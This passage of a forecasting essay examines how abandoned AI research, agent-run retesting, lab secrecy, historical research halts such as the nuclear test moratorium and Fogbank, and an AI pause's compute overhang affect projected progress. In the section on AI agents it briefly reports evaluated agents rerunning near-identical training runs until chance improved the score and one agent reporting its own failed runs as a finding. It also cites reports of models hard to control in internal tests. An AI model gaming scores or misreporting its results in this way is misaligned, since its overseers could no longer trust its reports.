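growth rate of A = θ × (1 − a(1 − s))^λ × A^(−β) × I^λ

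If a and s stay the same from year to year, the new factor is constant. A forecaster who estimates θ from past progress has already included it, so they get the same forecast without knowing a or s.

Suppose algorithmic progress has been threefold a year, with the values above. A forecaster reads that later projects recover half of all abandoned work and adds a bonus for it. Completed projects supply 60 units of useful research and recovered work another 20, so the forecaster speeds up projected progress by a third. Three years then bring four years' worth of progress, and the forecast is an 81-fold gain when it should be 27-fold. This calculation takes λ as 1 and ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Subtracting 40% from the trend because so many projects fail would be the same mistake in the other direction.

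### How long a delay do the losses cause?

The losses can also be expressed as a delay. Suppose research effort grows exponentially at a rate g. If a fixed fraction of it is wasted, the field has only as much useful research as it would otherwise have had some time earlier. That lag is:

delay = −ln(1 − a(1 − s)) / g years

When effort grows exponentially, the accumulated stock of research grows at the same rate, so g can be the growth rate of either. If the stock triples every year, g is ln 3, or about 1.10. If a is 0.4 and later projects recover nothing, the delay is 0.51/1.10 years, or about 5.6 months. If they recover half the value, the delay is about 2.4 months.

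These numbers are illustrative. The table keeps *a* at 0.4 and varies the growth rate. The 4.3% in the first row is an estimate of how fast research effort grew between 1930 and 2015. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* rounds it to 4% in its own calculations.

| Yearly growth in research | Delay if nothing is recovered | Delay if half is recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 12 years | 5 years |
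| Twofold | 8.8 months | 3.9 months |
| Threefold | 5.6 months | 2.4 months |
| Fivefold | 3.8 months | 1.7 months |

A field that triples its research every year can replace a loss of 40% of all its research within months, whereas a slow-growing field would take more than a decade.

The delays in the table are relative to a hypothetical field in which no work is wasted, so a forecaster shouldn't add them to a historical trend. Instead, the forecast should shift by the change in the delay. If the recovered fraction fell from a half to a quarter, the delay at threefold growth would rise from 2.4 months to 3.9, and the forecast should eventually become about a month and a half later. After the first year the shift would be only about one month, because the older research would be unaffected.

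The formula also assumes that later projects recover the value immediately. If they take two years, the research stock is nine times as large by then, so the recovered work adds only a ninth as much in relative terms. The delay is then 5.2 months, almost as long as if nothing had been recovered. Slow reuse of ordinary work in a fast-growing field therefore does little to shorten the delay.

The estimated delays also depend heavily on several other assumptions. The formula gives abandoned research the same value per dollar as completed research, before any loss. That is probably too generous, and a lower value would shorten the delays. The formula also assumes that research keeps growing at the same rate despite the losses. This may be wrong if AI systems do much of the research, because weaker systems would slow it down. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that a one-point gain on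 Epoch AI's capability index has recently raised research productivity by about 9%.

The formula usually gives a very short delay for a single closure. If a project accounted for 1% of the field's research stock and all of it were lost, the delay at threefold growth would be about three days. One objection is that a project might hold an idea worth far more than its share of the spending.

### Where algorithmic progress comes from

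Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give some support to that objection. They reconstruct a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. At 2023 levels of compute, the move from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, while all the improvements whose benefit doesn't depend on scale together account for a factor of 2.6.

At 2.1-fold a year, a 352-fold improvement equals nearly eight years of progress, while a typical small improvement of 1.2-fold equals about three months. An abandoned project that held the only copy of an idea like the Transformer would matter a great deal, although other researchers would probably find something similar in much less than eight years.

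Ideas of this kind are also easy to abandon by mistake, because researchers normally test new methods on small models first. As an invented example, suppose a new method is 10% less efficient than the standard one in a small test, but its relative efficiency rises with the 0.05 power of compute. It would break even at about eight times the compute of the test, and at a million times the compute it would be about 1.8 times as efficient as the standard method (0.9 × 1,000,000^0.05). A team that looked only at the small test would have had good reason to drop it. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse at small scales and better at large ones.

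When a project closes because a small test went badly, a forecaster should treat that as weaker evidence against the idea than a failure at full scale. The idea may deserve another look when compute is cheaper, though most such ideas are presumably bad.

Even an old idea that works may add less than its original tests suggested. Gundlach and colleagues measured improvements one at a time, and multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7-fold, but the improvements combined gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Some improvements apparently solve the same problem, so a method that looked impressive in 2019 may overlap with something developers have adopted since.

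These results come from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the figures for 2023 are extrapolations. The reconstructed gain is also smaller than an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold, by a factor of 6.5. Better data or many small untested improvements could explain part of the gap.

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model to GPT-2's level as quickly as possible on fixed hardware, shows in more detail where improvements come from. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that 77 records since May 2024 had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. Many of the records used techniques that already existed elsewhere. One in November 2024 used a pattern of connections from a 2015 computer-vision model and made training 8% faster.

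Old ideas can be useful years later, though the ones in this contest mostly came from published, successful work. One method that did well in the contest's small test also proved useful in much larger models. Muon, a method for updating a model's weights, made training 21% faster in the speedrun, and developers have since used it in models as large as Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

### Do AI agents make old ideas cheaper to retest?

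Laboratories have long lists of ideas that somebody tried once and dropped. Retesting them used to take up researchers' time, which was a good reason not to do it. AI agents could run the tests instead, which would raise s, the fraction of abandoned work that later projects recover.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested 20 models on eight open-ended research tasks, in areas such as choosing training data and training small language models. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments on one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same rules.

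The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best expert on each task, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to label 540 of the submissions by originality. None contained a component that didn't already exist in the literature, and most of the better ones combined known methods. That is a limitation for an inventor, but somebody has already invented the idea in a retest. (The human experts' submissions didn't contain any inventions either.)

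But the savings are mainly in wages. Forty hours on an H100 cost only about $100 at the prices Jaffe and Sherburn used. If a retest needs $1 million of compute for one large run, replacing an expert who costs $9,000 saves less than 1%. Agents can make small tests much cheaper, but they do little to reduce the cost of testing ideas that work only at scale, which may be the most valuable ones. Cunningham and Shetty similarly expect agents to do better on prompts and the software around a model, where tests are quick, than on pre-training, where testing whether a change works at scale is expensive.

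A test that uses few resources is useful only if its result is right. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked agents to develop a training method as good as SDPO, which has a model learn from its own mistakes. Two models that had never seen the SDPO paper got 3,000 GPU-hours each. The better one achieved 15% of SDPO's gains, after an adjustment for slower training.

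Testing newer models that had probably seen the paper during training is closer to retesting an old idea. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial copy of SDPO, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several negative experiments, even though the method works. If SDPO had been a forgotten idea on a laboratory's list, Fable 5.1 would have wrongly confirmed that it was worthless.

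Agents make errors in the other direction too. Both of the original models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which describes a separate set of tests on Epoch AI's own work, found that GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models, including those two, still failed in November to meet the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

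False positives matter a lot when good ideas are rare. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 shelved ideas and 10 of them would work today. An agent that recognises 60% of the good ideas and wrongly approves 5% of the bad ones will recommend about 56, of which six are good. The laboratory has a much shorter list, but it still has to test those 56 ideas at a larger scale, which is expensive.

Better selection would help, but the evidence that models can provide it is mixed. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among humans. Models seem better at predicting results. On four of the TasteVal tasks, they predicted an experiment's result from its description and the scores of earlier experiments. The best model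 closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the lowest error that random variation allows. A laboratory could use such predictions to decide which old experiments to repeat.

Even reliable agents might raise a forecast only once. Cunningham and Shetty compare research to picking apples with a robot that can reach only the lower branches. The robot quickly picks the apples it can reach, and running it again gains little until a taller robot is available. Similarly, if agents can properly test 300 of the 1,000 old ideas, a second pass with the same agents won't add another 300.

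In the earlier example, suppose agents raise the recovered fraction of abandoned work from 0.5 to 0.7. The useful share of research rises from 80% to 88%, and the forecast date moves earlier by ln(0.88/0.80)/1.10 years, or about one month. This is a modest effect for a large improvement in reuse. Agents may speed up new research by much more, but that speedup belongs in the estimate of research effort, not in a spillover bonus.

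### When secrecy makes laboratories repeat failures

Secrecy pushes the other way. A laboratory that hides its negative results leaves its competitors to discover the same dead ends for themselves.

Suppose every laboratory spends 40% of its research effort on dead ends, and half of that repeats a failure another laboratory already knows about. Out of 100 units of effort, 60 are productive, 20 are new failures and 20 are repeats. If the laboratories shared their failures, they could spend the 20 repeated units on new attempts. At the same success rate of 60 in 80, they would have 75 productive units, a quarter more. With threefold annual growth, the field would be about 2.4 months further ahead.

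Duplicated work of this sort is one reason λ in the equation would be below 1. With the value of 0.75 from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, doubling research effort raises the speed of progress by only 68%. Hiring less experienced researchers, for example, could also keep λ low, so we can't use λ to work out how much work is duplicated.

The trend already reflects a steady level of secrecy, just as it reflects a steady rate of abandonment. But frontier laboratories now publish less, so a forecaster who relies on data from the more open years should expect somewhat slower progress than the trend implies, unless enough researchers change employers to make up for the missing papers. It's hard to tell how reduced publication and researcher movement balance out, because there is no good measurement of how often AI laboratories repeat each other's failures. Cunningham and colleagues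 ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing and how they divide research spending among staff, data and compute, which would at least make the trend inside laboratories easier to see.

Repeating a failed experiment isn't always a waste. If a small test wrongly rejects a good idea 40% of the time and everyone trusts the first laboratory's result, the field loses the idea 40% of the time. If five laboratories test it independently, the chance that all of them reject it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The real benefit is smaller, because laboratories use similar small tests and will often make the same mistake. Still, some duplication is probably worthwhile for ideas whose value appears only at large scale.

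### What to do when a project closes

How much a project's closure should change a forecast depends on what is being forecast. One closure is normally part of the background rate, so it should barely change a forecast of the general pace of AI progress. A run of closures with a common cause, or a change in what laboratories keep and share, is better evidence that a or s has changed.

A single project can matter much more to a forecast of one capability. Suppose a company closes a project to build an AI system that runs a chemistry laboratory. Before the closure, a forecaster gave the company a 30% chance of succeeding by 2030 and its rivals a combined chance of 40%. If these chances were independent, the probability that somebody would succeed was 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58%.

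How much the forecast should change depends on why the project closed. If the budget ran out, the forecaster has learned little about the method and can leave the rivals' chance at 40%. If the method failed in a convincing test and the rivals use it too, their chance should fall, perhaps to 30%. If the company merged the project into another team with the same goal, most of the original 30% should stay. A project withheld for safety reasons may already have the capability, so the forecast of when it exists should hardly change, while the forecast of its public release should move back. Companies often give incomplete reasons, so it is sensible to spread the estimate over two or three explanations.

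The forecast should depend on who keeps the people and the results. If the whole team joins a rival and continues the same work, the rivals' chance of reaching the capability might rise from 40% to 45%. It should rise less if the team scatters or moves to unrelated problems. If the company keeps the code, weights and records, the forecaster can allow a few percentage points for a restart. Results published before the closure were already available to everyone, so they aren't a reason to change the forecast.

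**The effect of a closure depends on whether rivals are pursuing the same goal.** In the budget case, where the team joins a rival, the overall probability falls from 58% to 45%. Without rivals, it would have fallen from 30% to the chance of a restart. The 58% was probably too high, because projects with the same goal tend to get stuck on the same obstacles. A forecaster who allows for this will start with a lower probability and reduce it less when one project closes.

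Knowing **what constraint would have to lift** for a project to be revived gives the forecaster something to watch for and sometimes a date. If the method worked but needed 100 times as much training compute as the company could afford, and the compute available for such projects grows fivefold a year, the constraint should lift in a little under three years. It is much harder to predict when a legal restriction will end. The forecaster should base the chance of a revival more on these dates than on any general rate of reuse, which for AI is too uncertain to be much help. The forecast should also allow for somebody finding a way around the constraint. For example, a shortage of robot data held back OpenAI's first robotics team, and researchers later got around that shortage by using general-purpose models.

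## What became of the knowledge when earlier research was halted by policy?

A law or an agreement can close many projects on the same day, and scientists and governments have halted research this way several times. In four well-known cases from biology and nuclear weapons, most of the work resumed within a year or two of the halt's end, and some of it much sooner. But each halt covered only part of a field, and most researchers carried on with something closely related. In another case from nuclear weapons work, the people left and took much of the knowledge with them.

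### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they didn't already carry. The other would have put DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, into bacteria. Scientists could go on using the same techniques for other purposes.

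The halt was voluntary and lasted about seven months. As far as anyone knows, biologists in other countries respected it. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with rules that required stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into formal guidelines the next year, and a few kinds of experiment remained off limits.

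Nobody seems to have measured how the seven-month pause affected output, and it was probably too short to have a detectable effect. The researchers stayed in the field. By 1977 a team had used bacteria to make a human hormone, and human insulin followed in 1978. The tools also improved, partly because of safety worries. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, bred a strain of bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory.

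The later rules probably affected research more than the halt did. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy a natural insulin gene had to work in a British military laboratory because it needed stricter containment than it had at home. A rival team from Genentech and the City of Hope research centre built its insulin gene chemically, so the strictest rules didn't apply, and it succeeded first.

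### Stem cells, 2001 to 2009

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998, by a method that destroys embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush decided that federal grants could pay for research on cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory) that already existed, but not for creating or studying new ones. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private, state or local money. President Obama overturned the policy in March 2009.

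The restriction was odd because it also allowed the first federal grants for this research. The Clinton administration had invited applications but made no awards. Scientists mostly lost funding they had expected to get.

In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated how far the policy held back American research. For 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells, they counted citations each year from American and foreign authors separately. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field had also taken off in the United States in 1998, but no comparable policy affected it. If citations from American authors fell relative to those from foreign authors in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy is the likely reason.

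To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose American and foreign authors each wrote 100 citing papers a year in each field before 2001. A few years later, each group writes 300 a year on RNA interference, but on stem cells the Americans write 120 and the foreign authors 200. American stem cell research has grown by a fifth, yet it is 40% below where it would be if it had kept pace with foreign research, as it did in RNA interference.

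The actual shortfall was 35% to 40%. Most of it came between 2001 and 2003, and American research recovered between 2004 and 2007, while the policy was still in force. Research at the 25 leading US universities recovered almost completely, and American papers with foreign co-authors were less affected than those without. Furman and colleagues conclude that some researchers worked with partners in countries with looser rules, while leading universities found other money. Harvard, for example, raised funds from private donors. State governments also promised money, but the first state grants, from New Jersey, came in December 2005, too late to have started the recovery.

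Working around the policy was expensive because a scientist who used both federal money and unapproved cell lines needed two physically separate laboratories. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute mentioned limiting his effort in the field because of the time it took, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*. The approved lines were a poor substitute because mouse cells had contaminated most of them. A few people left the country. The best known was Roger Pedersen, who announced in July 2001, a few weeks before Bush's decision, that he would move from San Francisco to Cambridge.

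The estimate compares American research with foreign research, so it doesn't measure how much the world lost. If foreign laboratories took up some of the work that Americans dropped, the worldwide loss was smaller than 35% to 40% of American output. Citation counts also give a breakthrough no more weight than a routine paper. The most important advance of the period came from Japan, where Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory turned ordinary cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells in 2006 and 2007, without using embryos. The controversy over embryos made such a method more attractive, but scientists would have wanted one anyway.

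### Virus experiments, 2014 to 2017

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that were likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Researchers could still study natural strains, and agencies could exempt a project that they considered urgent for public health or national security. The government also asked privately funded scientists to stop such experiments.

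The NIH director later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency had exempted ten of them while the pause was in force. Nobody has measured the effect on research output. With so few projects, normal year-to-year variation would probably hide it.

The US funding pause ended in December 2017, but work didn't restart immediately because each project now needed a special review. Two leading influenza groups, Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier's in the Netherlands, were still preparing to resume their experiments in early 2019. Both had stayed in influenza research throughout the pause and had already been through a year-long voluntary halt in 2012. A national funding pause can also affect research abroad, as it did with Fouchier's group, which depended partly on American money. Other governments could still fund similar experiments.

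Gene sequencing and synthesis kept getting cheaper during the three-year pause, so the researchers came back to better tools. The delay after 2017 was not caused by lost knowledge. A forecaster who counted only the pause would have expected these experiments more than a year too early.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958. France, which had not joined them, exploded its first bomb in 1960. The three countries that had stopped testing went on designing weapons, and American scientists secretly ran a few dozen experiments that released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT.

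The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. The Soviets carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made. The Americans carried out nearly 100 in 1962. Judged only by the number of tests, the programmes appeared to have lost nothing, and perhaps to have built up a queue of designs to try.

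For a 1995 article reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of American nuclear weapons laboratories. The older interviewees remembered that without tests, people relied more on computer programs and trusted them more. Some senior staff left towards the end of the moratorium, and their younger colleagues were then especially likely to believe the calculations.

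Some of the calculations were wrong. Many American weapons used tritium, a form of hydrogen that strengthens the explosion but slowly decays. When testing resumed, the laboratories found that they had badly underestimated how this decay affected the weapons, which raised doubts about much of the existing arsenal.

Memories recorded thirty years later are weak evidence of how confident people felt at the time, and many weapons designers had a professional interest in opposing test bans. The tritium mistake is harder to dismiss. During the moratorium, designers could keep working on weapons without the one kind of experiment that could correct their mistakes.

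### Could people forget how to make a nuclear weapon?

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons could be partly "uninvented", although most experts assume they cannot be because the physics is in thousands of books. They say that designing a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, which designers learn by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing their own predictions fail. If everyone stopped designing weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, those skills could die out. A country could still build a bomb after that, but it would have to reinvent much of the work, even with the old documents.

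The first piece of evidence is the wartime atomic bomb project. By early 1943 physicists understood the principle of the bomb, and Eugene Wigner told Edward Teller that the rest would be easy once they had the plutonium. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for six theoretical physicists and twelve experimental ones, plus assistants and secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the extra work was practical, such as learning how to cast high explosives without cracks or bubbles and how to melt plutonium without ruining the container.

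The interviews suggest that designers still needed experience after decades of computing. They considered a prediction pretty good if the explosion came within 25% of it. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful, and the country had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One of them had tried to write everything down in a classified textbook and found it impossible.

Countries that tried to copy an existing bomb still needed years to do it. The Soviet Union had a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs but took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five, although about twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and it had to change the design along the way. According to American officials, Pakistan received a proven Chinese design and then spent several years learning to make it work.

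The design work was probably easier than these delays suggest. Each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which was usually the larger job, and Britain gave its programme fewer resources than the United States had given its own. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, and also point out that the first tests outside the United States all seem to have worked, which fits poorly with a theory that emphasises local know-how. Three of the four countries that later moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the United States had.

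There are other reasons to expect a rebuilding effort to go faster than the original. Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible, so nobody would spend years wondering whether it is. Engineers in nuclear power and conventional explosives would still have many of the relevant skills. A government might also settle for a crude weapon, whereas the people interviewed had mostly worked on sophisticated ones.

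Better equipment also helps, though perhaps less than expected. Iraq bought furnaces, specialised presses and high-speed cameras from abroad, and had plenty of computing power. It started its nuclear weapons programme in the mid-1970s and still had no bomb in 1991. A shortage of skilled people was one reason, but Israel had also bombed its reactor in 1981.

On balance, the evidence supports the modest claim that a long gap would make rebuilding slow and expensive. It gives much less support to the claim that the capability would disappear. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992 and continued to certify its warheads for more than thirty years, using simulations and laboratory experiments. This record doesn't really test the two-generation claim, because the laboratories stayed open and worked hard to pass on what they knew. A Los Alamos National Laboratory magazine (2026) describes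 new ways of teaching weapons work and a research centre for preserving knowledge.

Later writers have used the argument in different ways. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons programme, along with removing its materials and institutions and changing how people think about the weapons. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a paper by Ford, who warns that a disarmed country may find it very hard to relearn weapons design after a long break. If so, it couldn't count on rearming quickly in a crisis.

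### Fogbank

A smaller loss of this kind has already happened with Fogbank, the code name for a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s and stopped because it had enough. In 2000 it decided to resume production to refurbish the ageing warheads, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

When the United States began refurbishing nuclear warheads, hardly anybody still knew how to make some of the parts. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) examines the refurbishment. According to a passage quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts*, the responsible agency "had kept few records of the process" and almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left.

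Bringing back the old process produced Fogbank with faults. Los Alamos scientists eventually found that one of the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which modern methods removed. The workers of the 1980s hadn't known the impurity mattered, so even a complete record of what they knew would have left that out.

The agency has been producing the material successfully since spring 2008, according to an official statement reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Recovery therefore took about eight years from the decision to restart, including preparing a plant. The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. Lost knowledge doesn't account for the whole delay, because the Arms Control Association, summarising the auditors' findings, also blames an unrealistic schedule, disagreements over safety and poor management.

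Some officials had used the trouble with Fogbank to argue for designing new warheads instead of maintaining old ones. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, written by critics of the weapons programme, replies that the government only had to make Fogbank a priority. That is partly fair, but the government also had old records, examples of the finished material and a large scientific staff, and an organisation without those might have given up.

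### Why the halts did so little lasting damage

The table compares the four halts and adds Fogbank, where production stopped for ordinary reasons and not because of a ban.

| Case | What stopped | Did people stay in the field? | Did work continue elsewhere? | Did the tools improve? | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Two kinds of experiment | Yes | Hardly any of the banned work | Yes | Almost at once, under new rules |
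| Stem cells | Federal funding for new cell lines | Mostly | Yes, abroad and with private money | Yes | Largely between 2004 and 2007, before the policy ended |
| Virus experiments | US funding for certain experiments on three kinds of virus | The leading groups did | It could, with other funding | Yes | Ten projects during the pause, two more over a year after it |
| Nuclear tests | Nearly all explosions, but not design | Mostly, though some senior staff left | In France | Yes, especially computers | Immediate for testing, slower for judgement |
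| Fogbank | All production | Almost nobody | No | Yes, but cleaner ingredients caused a fault | About eight years |

All four halts allowed most of the surrounding research to continue, which is probably the main reason people stayed. A virologist who can't modify a flu virus can still study natural ones and keep a laboratory running. None of these cases shows what happens when a whole field closes and its members have to find other work. Fogbank comes closest, and it had the slowest recovery. But it also had the longest gap and was a low priority for years, so the departure of its experts can't be the only reason the recovery was slow.

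Work elsewhere helped American stem cell researchers keep up, but recombinant DNA researchers didn't need such help because their halt was short. Better tools usually helped too, but Fogbank shows that an old method may depend on defects in the equipment or ingredients used at the time.

AI shares some features with each case. Like weapons designers, the people who train large models rely on judgement they have only partly written down. General-purpose computers would keep improving during most kinds of halt, as sequencing machines did. Developers in other countries could also continue unless the halt covered them too.

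AI knowledge is easier to store, however. A laboratory can copy its code, training logs and model weights exactly, which was impossible with the Fogbank process, and a saved model will still run years later if somebody keeps suitable software. Companies pay for most frontier AI, so a limit on government grants like the one that held back stem cell research in 2001 would barely affect it. Berg's letter went to a small group of academics who mostly knew one another, whereas AI developers are large companies competing for customers.

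The nuclear test moratorium may be the most useful comparison for a halt that bans large training runs but allows small ones. Researchers would keep running small experiments and using the results to predict how a large model would behave. They might well become more confident in those predictions despite having no new large model to test them against.

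## What would an AI pause leave to build on when it ended?

A pause that only limited the size of training runs would leave a lot to build on. Chipmakers would keep selling chips and researchers would keep finding better methods, and companies could use both as soon as the limit ended. A pause that also covered research would leave less, but it would be much harder to enforce. In either case, companies would still have the models they had already trained, including some that the public has never used.

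### Where an overhang comes from

An *overhang* is the potential for rapid capability gains that builds up while something holds development back. Suppose that for two years a law limits every training run to the size of today's largest. Chip sales keep growing, so when the law expires, companies can train a much larger model than any that exists.

*Cruxes for overhang*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses "overhang" in roughly this way, to mean how far leading companies could quickly scale up training if they wanted to and the rules let them. Chips can pile up, and so can better algorithms, which would let companies get more out of each chip. Better algorithms would also improve the smaller models that the law still permitted, so some of their benefit would arrive during the pause.

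Companies would also accumulate research that they couldn't use yet, such as methods that had worked in small tests and projects the pause had interrupted. Some companies also keep strong models private, and could release them without any new training.

After a pause, a company with enough chips could start a larger training run within weeks. Shelved methods would take longer to use because the company would have to retest them first, and most would presumably turn out to be worthless.

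### The argument that a pause would backfire

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose made one of the fullest cases against a pause, and overhang was central to it. Most pause proposals didn't cover research on chips, which are hard to restrict because gamers, scientists and many others use them. The computing power a dollar buys had been doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, it would be 16 times as high after a ten-year pause. If the pause ended all at once, AI companies could use the whole improvement immediately. Ending it gradually would help, but Belrose still expected training compute to grow unnaturally fast.

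Belrose worried about sudden progress mainly because it would disrupt how researchers make AI safe. They test a model, find its flaws and try to fix them, and they can use each generation of models to help check the next. A sudden jump would leave them little time for this.

The pause would also limit safety researchers to testing ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models, which Belrose considered fairly well behaved already. Belrose thought safety research had gone badly before 2020, when researchers had no capable models to experiment on and spent their time on theories that proved useless or misleading. Belrose was otherwise optimistic about safety, largely because developers can inspect and adjust every connection in a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain.

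Belrose also thought a worldwide pause was unlikely. If only some countries paused, the researchers least worried about safety would go to work for the others, whose governments would invest more in the hope of getting ahead. Companies in the pausing countries would look for loopholes. A worldwide pause might be even worse, because an authority strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

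Parts of this argument are now weaker. Researchers in a pause that started now would have far more capable models than GPT-4 to study. Gradual progress also doesn't seem to have kept safety research up to date. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who described models that are difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests.

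The argument about chips now looks stronger. Belrose counted only improvements in price, but companies also buy more chips every year. If the world's stock of AI computing power grows as fast as sales, at 2.5-fold a year, it will be about six times as large after two years.

Supporters of a pause reply that a successful one would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and that governments would lift it only when they agreed it was safe to go on. Such a pause would prevent most of the overhang. But Belrose objected to the pause that governments are likely to adopt, and a limit on the largest training runs is much easier to pass than a ban on research.

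### Has this happened with other technologies?

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a steady trend, followed by a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then rapid growth back to the trend. No technology clearly fitted this pattern.

The land speed record came closest to returning to its earlier trend after an interruption. Nobody broke the record between 1939 and 1947, and it didn't rise much until 1963, when jet-powered cars began two years of very rapid progress. The Second World War had interrupted record attempts while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, and private buyers couldn't easily get these engines until after 1958. Speeds still didn't quite return to the earlier trend, and progress soon stalled again.

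Optical cables did return to their trend after a pause, but the pause was caused by a technical problem that took three simultaneous changes to solve. The American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933 had an outside cause, but other countries kept producing alcohol at scale. AI Impacts found no usable data on production costs, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

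Several things could explain why catch-up growth is rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with other rules, as they did with recombinant DNA. A ban also scares off investors and makes students choose other careers. It may even slow progress on the technology's inputs. AI companies are among the main buyers of advanced chips, whereas jet engine makers didn't depend on racing drivers.

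Only technologies that an outside event halted can test the idea, and the survey names very few of those, so the several hundred graphs are weaker evidence than they may seem. The rush of nuclear tests after the moratorium of 1958 to 1961 looks more like a catch-up, though the number of explosions is a poor measure of weapon quality.

A reader suggested another case, the naval treaties that limited battleships from 1922. The United States went from about seven aircraft carriers before the Second World War to the equivalent of 61 in 1945, counting each small escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-sized one. A naval historian replied that without the war, the country wouldn't have built nearly as many. Figures for total warship tonnage seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers, and they contained errors of up to a factor of ten. The case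 is therefore hard to use as evidence of an overhang.

The 1922 naval treaty is better evidence of where restricted work goes. It allowed the United States and Japan to turn unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, and aircraft designers kept improving the planes that would fly from them. The treaty stopped the battlecruiser projects and moved their hulls and shipyards to carriers, which turned out to matter more.

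AI may be an exception to the general pattern. A reader of AI Impacts' blog pointed out that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, so progress stops when the research does. Progress in AI may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the survey, but it applies only if chip production continues, which depends on how governments design the pause.

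### What the disagreement depends on

*Cruxes for overhang* asks what happens when a company stops scaling up and later starts again. The company might quickly catch up to where it would have been without the pause, or it might continue from where it stopped at its old speed. AI Impacts expects something in between.

Somebody could have trained a model the size of GPT-4 in 2018, four years earlier. If algorithms improved threefold a year over that period, the 2018 model would have performed like a 2022 model trained with about 1/80 of the compute. Extra chips would therefore allow a full catch-up after a pause only if algorithms had kept improving during it.

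It is also unclear whether the pause would end suddenly. It could if the law expires on a fixed date, a court strikes it down, or a government drops it in a panic about a foreign competitor. If the limit rises slowly, companies can't use the spare chips all at once. If the pause never ends and nobody can evade it, the overhang doesn't matter.

Progress in AI also leads to more progress. Better models bring in revenue, investors and talented staff, and they help with research. Companies learn from each large training run how to do the next one. A pause would interrupt this, which is why AI Impacts doubts that a company could catch up completely.

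Finally, even people who agree about the size of the jump may disagree about how bad it would be. Two years of progress in a single step would leave society less time to adapt than the same progress spread over two years. The delay might still be worth it if safety researchers made good use of the pause.

### A cap on large training runs

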